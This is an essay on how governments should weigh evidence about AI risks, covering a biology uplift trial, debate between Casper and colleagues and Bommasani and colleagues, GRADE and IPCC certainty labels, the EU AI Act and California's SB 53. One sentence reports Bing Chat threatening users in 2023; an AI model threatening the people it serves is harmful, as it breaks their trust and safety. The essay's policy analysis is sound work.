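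The trial and the cards are more useful together. Hong and colleagues think strong scores on biology tests may overestimate how much AI helps a novice in the lab. That gap between scores and practical help could persist in newer models, so a curator could read the scores in their cards with some caution. But nobody knows how much the gap has narrowed since the trial, so it can't show that a new model is harmless.

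### The case against waiting for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can be self-defeating, because much of the evidence will never appear without regulation.

Their argument starts with how people get evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. For instance, they can easily catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group, but have more trouble with the subtler associations it makes. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. Engineers had seen nine successful launches when they neglected warnings before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight.

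Nine safe flights in a row are weak evidence of safety, because such a run would happen about 5% of the time even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster. The absence of serious harm so far is similarly weak evidence that a new AI model is safe, particularly if people have used it for only a few weeks.

Casper and colleagues add that the companies facing regulation pay for much of the research. They compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades calling for more study while the harm continued. The comparison gives reason to question the companies' motives, but it doesn't show that a given call for evidence is wrong. Tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already existed, whereas for some AI risks the evidence is missing and an honest person could ask for more.

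Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them document their tests. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing information and usually cost less.

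"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Governments could set up institutes to study AI, make developers register their largest models, and require reports on risk assessments, security and serious incidents. Developers would give the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, and the law would protect employees who report violations. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the document against them in court. A duty to keep records would remove some of the advantage of not knowing about risks.

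By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures as of February 2025. China and South Korea had adopted three each, and Canada, the UK and the United States one each. Brazil had only proposed measures. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, the measure that would do most to reduce reliance on self-reported evidence. The count is now old, and several of these governments have since passed or changed AI rules.

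Casper and colleagues answer the objection that process rules are burdensome by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also argue that reporting rules would lead to harsher ones only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is a proper use of evidence. Their claim that the risk of needless paperwork is practically negligible is less convincing. It may be true of registration, but a process rule that makes a developer wait for an outside assessor before releasing a model delays the product much as a substantive rule would.

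### The case for evidence first

Casper and colleagues criticize a broad group, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. They also criticize Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from superhuman AI is not meaningful because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

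Casper and colleagues' main academic target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Its central claim is that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy in response. Casper and colleagues call its proposed milestones too vague to act on. They also point out that five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. At least three of the five have since listed such ties in print.

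This criticism understates the case for evidence-led policy. A government that acts on a mistaken theory can waste money, protect nobody and discredit later attempts. Supporters therefore want governments to consider marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Hong and colleagues tested for this in their trial by giving both groups internet access. Without a comparison group, an observer who saw four AI users finish the tasks could have concluded that AI had taught them how.

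Supporters have also become more specific about how to get the evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more to the public, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also suggest if-then rules, in which a government decides in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears, so that people who disagree about whether it will appear can still agree on the response.

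The two sides therefore agree on most of what a government could do this year. Both want developers to disclose more, outsiders to test more and somebody to record incidents. Bommasani and Casper are both in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is coming in. Bommasani's side would put it on those who want strict limits. Casper and colleagues worry that companies could then avoid those limits by withholding evidence.

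They seem to be right about reporting rules, while Bommasani's side seems to be right about expensive or irreversible measures. The hard cases are measures that are both expensive and urgent, such as keeping a model off the market because it might help someone start an epidemic. For those, a government has to weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act, and more research into AI can't replace that judgment.

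### Which sources to admit

A curator must also decide what to require of each source. The first full International AI Safety Report did not require peer review. Its criteria were originality, influence, and openness about methods and limits. These are sensible, except that influence favours older studies because it takes time to build.

It is better to judge a study by its methods than by where it was published. Hong and colleagues released their trial as a preprint, but it has a registered plan, blind assessment and a frank list of weaknesses, which many journal articles lack. A rule against preprints would exclude this trial but admit a journal article that does not identify the version of ChatGPT it tested.

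Each type of source can support some claims and not others:

| Source | Supports a claim that | Ask for | Gives weak support to a claim that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Named models produced a result in a described test | Full methods, ideally with a plan registered in advance | Other researchers have checked the result |
| Company report | A model could do something under stated settings | Exact version, safeguards, settings and corrections | The model is safe |
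| Incident report | Someone has publicly alleged a kind of harm | A source independent of the company | The harm is common or rare |
| Forecast | Informed people expected something on a given date | A resolution rule and the forecasters' record | AI can or cannot do it now |
| Expert judgement | Specialists hold a view where good studies are missing | Their names, interests and range of opinion | Their own research is correct |

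Evidence bases should include forecasts, partly because people can check them later. Before the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both numbers were far too high. By contrast, experts had greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on the FrontierMath test. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they count against any rule that experts always overestimate or always underestimate AI's progress.

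### Labelling how strong the evidence is

Once a source is included in the evidence base, readers need to know how far to trust it. A widely used system for this in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness, meaning the studies concern different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

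Under these rules, the biology trial would start with a rating of high certainty. A reviewer would probably lower the rating for imprecision, because so few people succeeded. If the question is whether today's models help people make weapons, the reviewer would lower it again for indirectness, since the trial used older models and stand-in tasks. The best trial available would then be rated low certainty, and most of the evidence in a system card would be rated lower.

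GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, so a government would be wrong to read "low" as advice to do nothing. Guideline writers normally avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low, but they may make one when a patient's life is in danger and a treatment might save it. An AI evidence base that makes no recommendations can still keep the two separate by rating how certain each finding is and leaving the decision to others.

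The IPCC rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement among sources as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence from very low to very high. Where it can estimate an outcome's probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%.

Such terms would make some AI claims easier to interpret. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing. In an IPCC report, "very likely" would mean a probability of at least 90%. The IPCC's scales would also suit questions that no trial can answer, such as whether people could lose control of AI, because authors can record limited evidence and low agreement instead of fitting the question to a medical format.

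Neither system was designed for evidence that goes out of date within months, so each label needs a date. GRADE comes closer to handling such evidence, because a reviewer can treat a test of an old model as indirect evidence about a new one.

### What European law asks for

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, already makes some developers look beyond their own tests. Companies can choose to follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories gather what the code calls model-independent information. Suggested methods include reviewing research, studying competing models, checking training data for tampering, analysing incident databases, forecasting trends, and interviewing experts or members of the public.

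Curated evidence bases have a practical use because a developer can hardly review past incidents unless someone has collected them. However, faults in these collections can carry over into the developer's risk assessment. For example, if journalists never report a type of harm, it may be missing from the incident database and then from the assessment. The developer also still chooses how thoroughly to search and how to weigh what it finds.

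The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN's. Under Article 90, the panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for stricter rules. The panel has to give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself.

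The evidence required rises with the severity of the response. Suspicion is enough for the panel to issue an alert and for the Commission to start asking questions. Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has produced "serious and substantiated concern". This is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend, because a lack of evidence is treated as a reason to investigate, not a reason to drop the matter. But the panel must first learn of a problem, and companies hold much of the information it would need.

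### Cases where evidence changed a decision

There are few documented cases of an evidence base changing a government's decision on frontier AI. In medicine the influence is often easy to trace, because the World Health Organization cites the Cochrane reviews behind its guidelines. Governments praise the International AI Safety Report and host its launches, but nobody seems to have shown that a particular finding in it made a government adopt, drop or rewrite a rule.

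California offers the best candidate. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a working group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), engaging with Newsom and his colleagues in the process. Bommasani and four of his co-authors on the 2024 article contributed. In July 2025, a month after the report came out, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, and said he was drawing on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

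The report clearly affected the text of the law. It is harder to tell whether the report changed the governor's mind, because SB 53 was also much milder than the bill he had vetoed. Unlike most evidence bases, the report offered policy principles as well as findings, and its writers worked with the official who would decide. An assessment without recommendations may be less likely to have the same effect.

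A clearer example comes from the companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. They acted because their tests had not shown that their models were safe, without waiting for proof of danger. But the companies ran these tests on their own models and could reverse the decision themselves.
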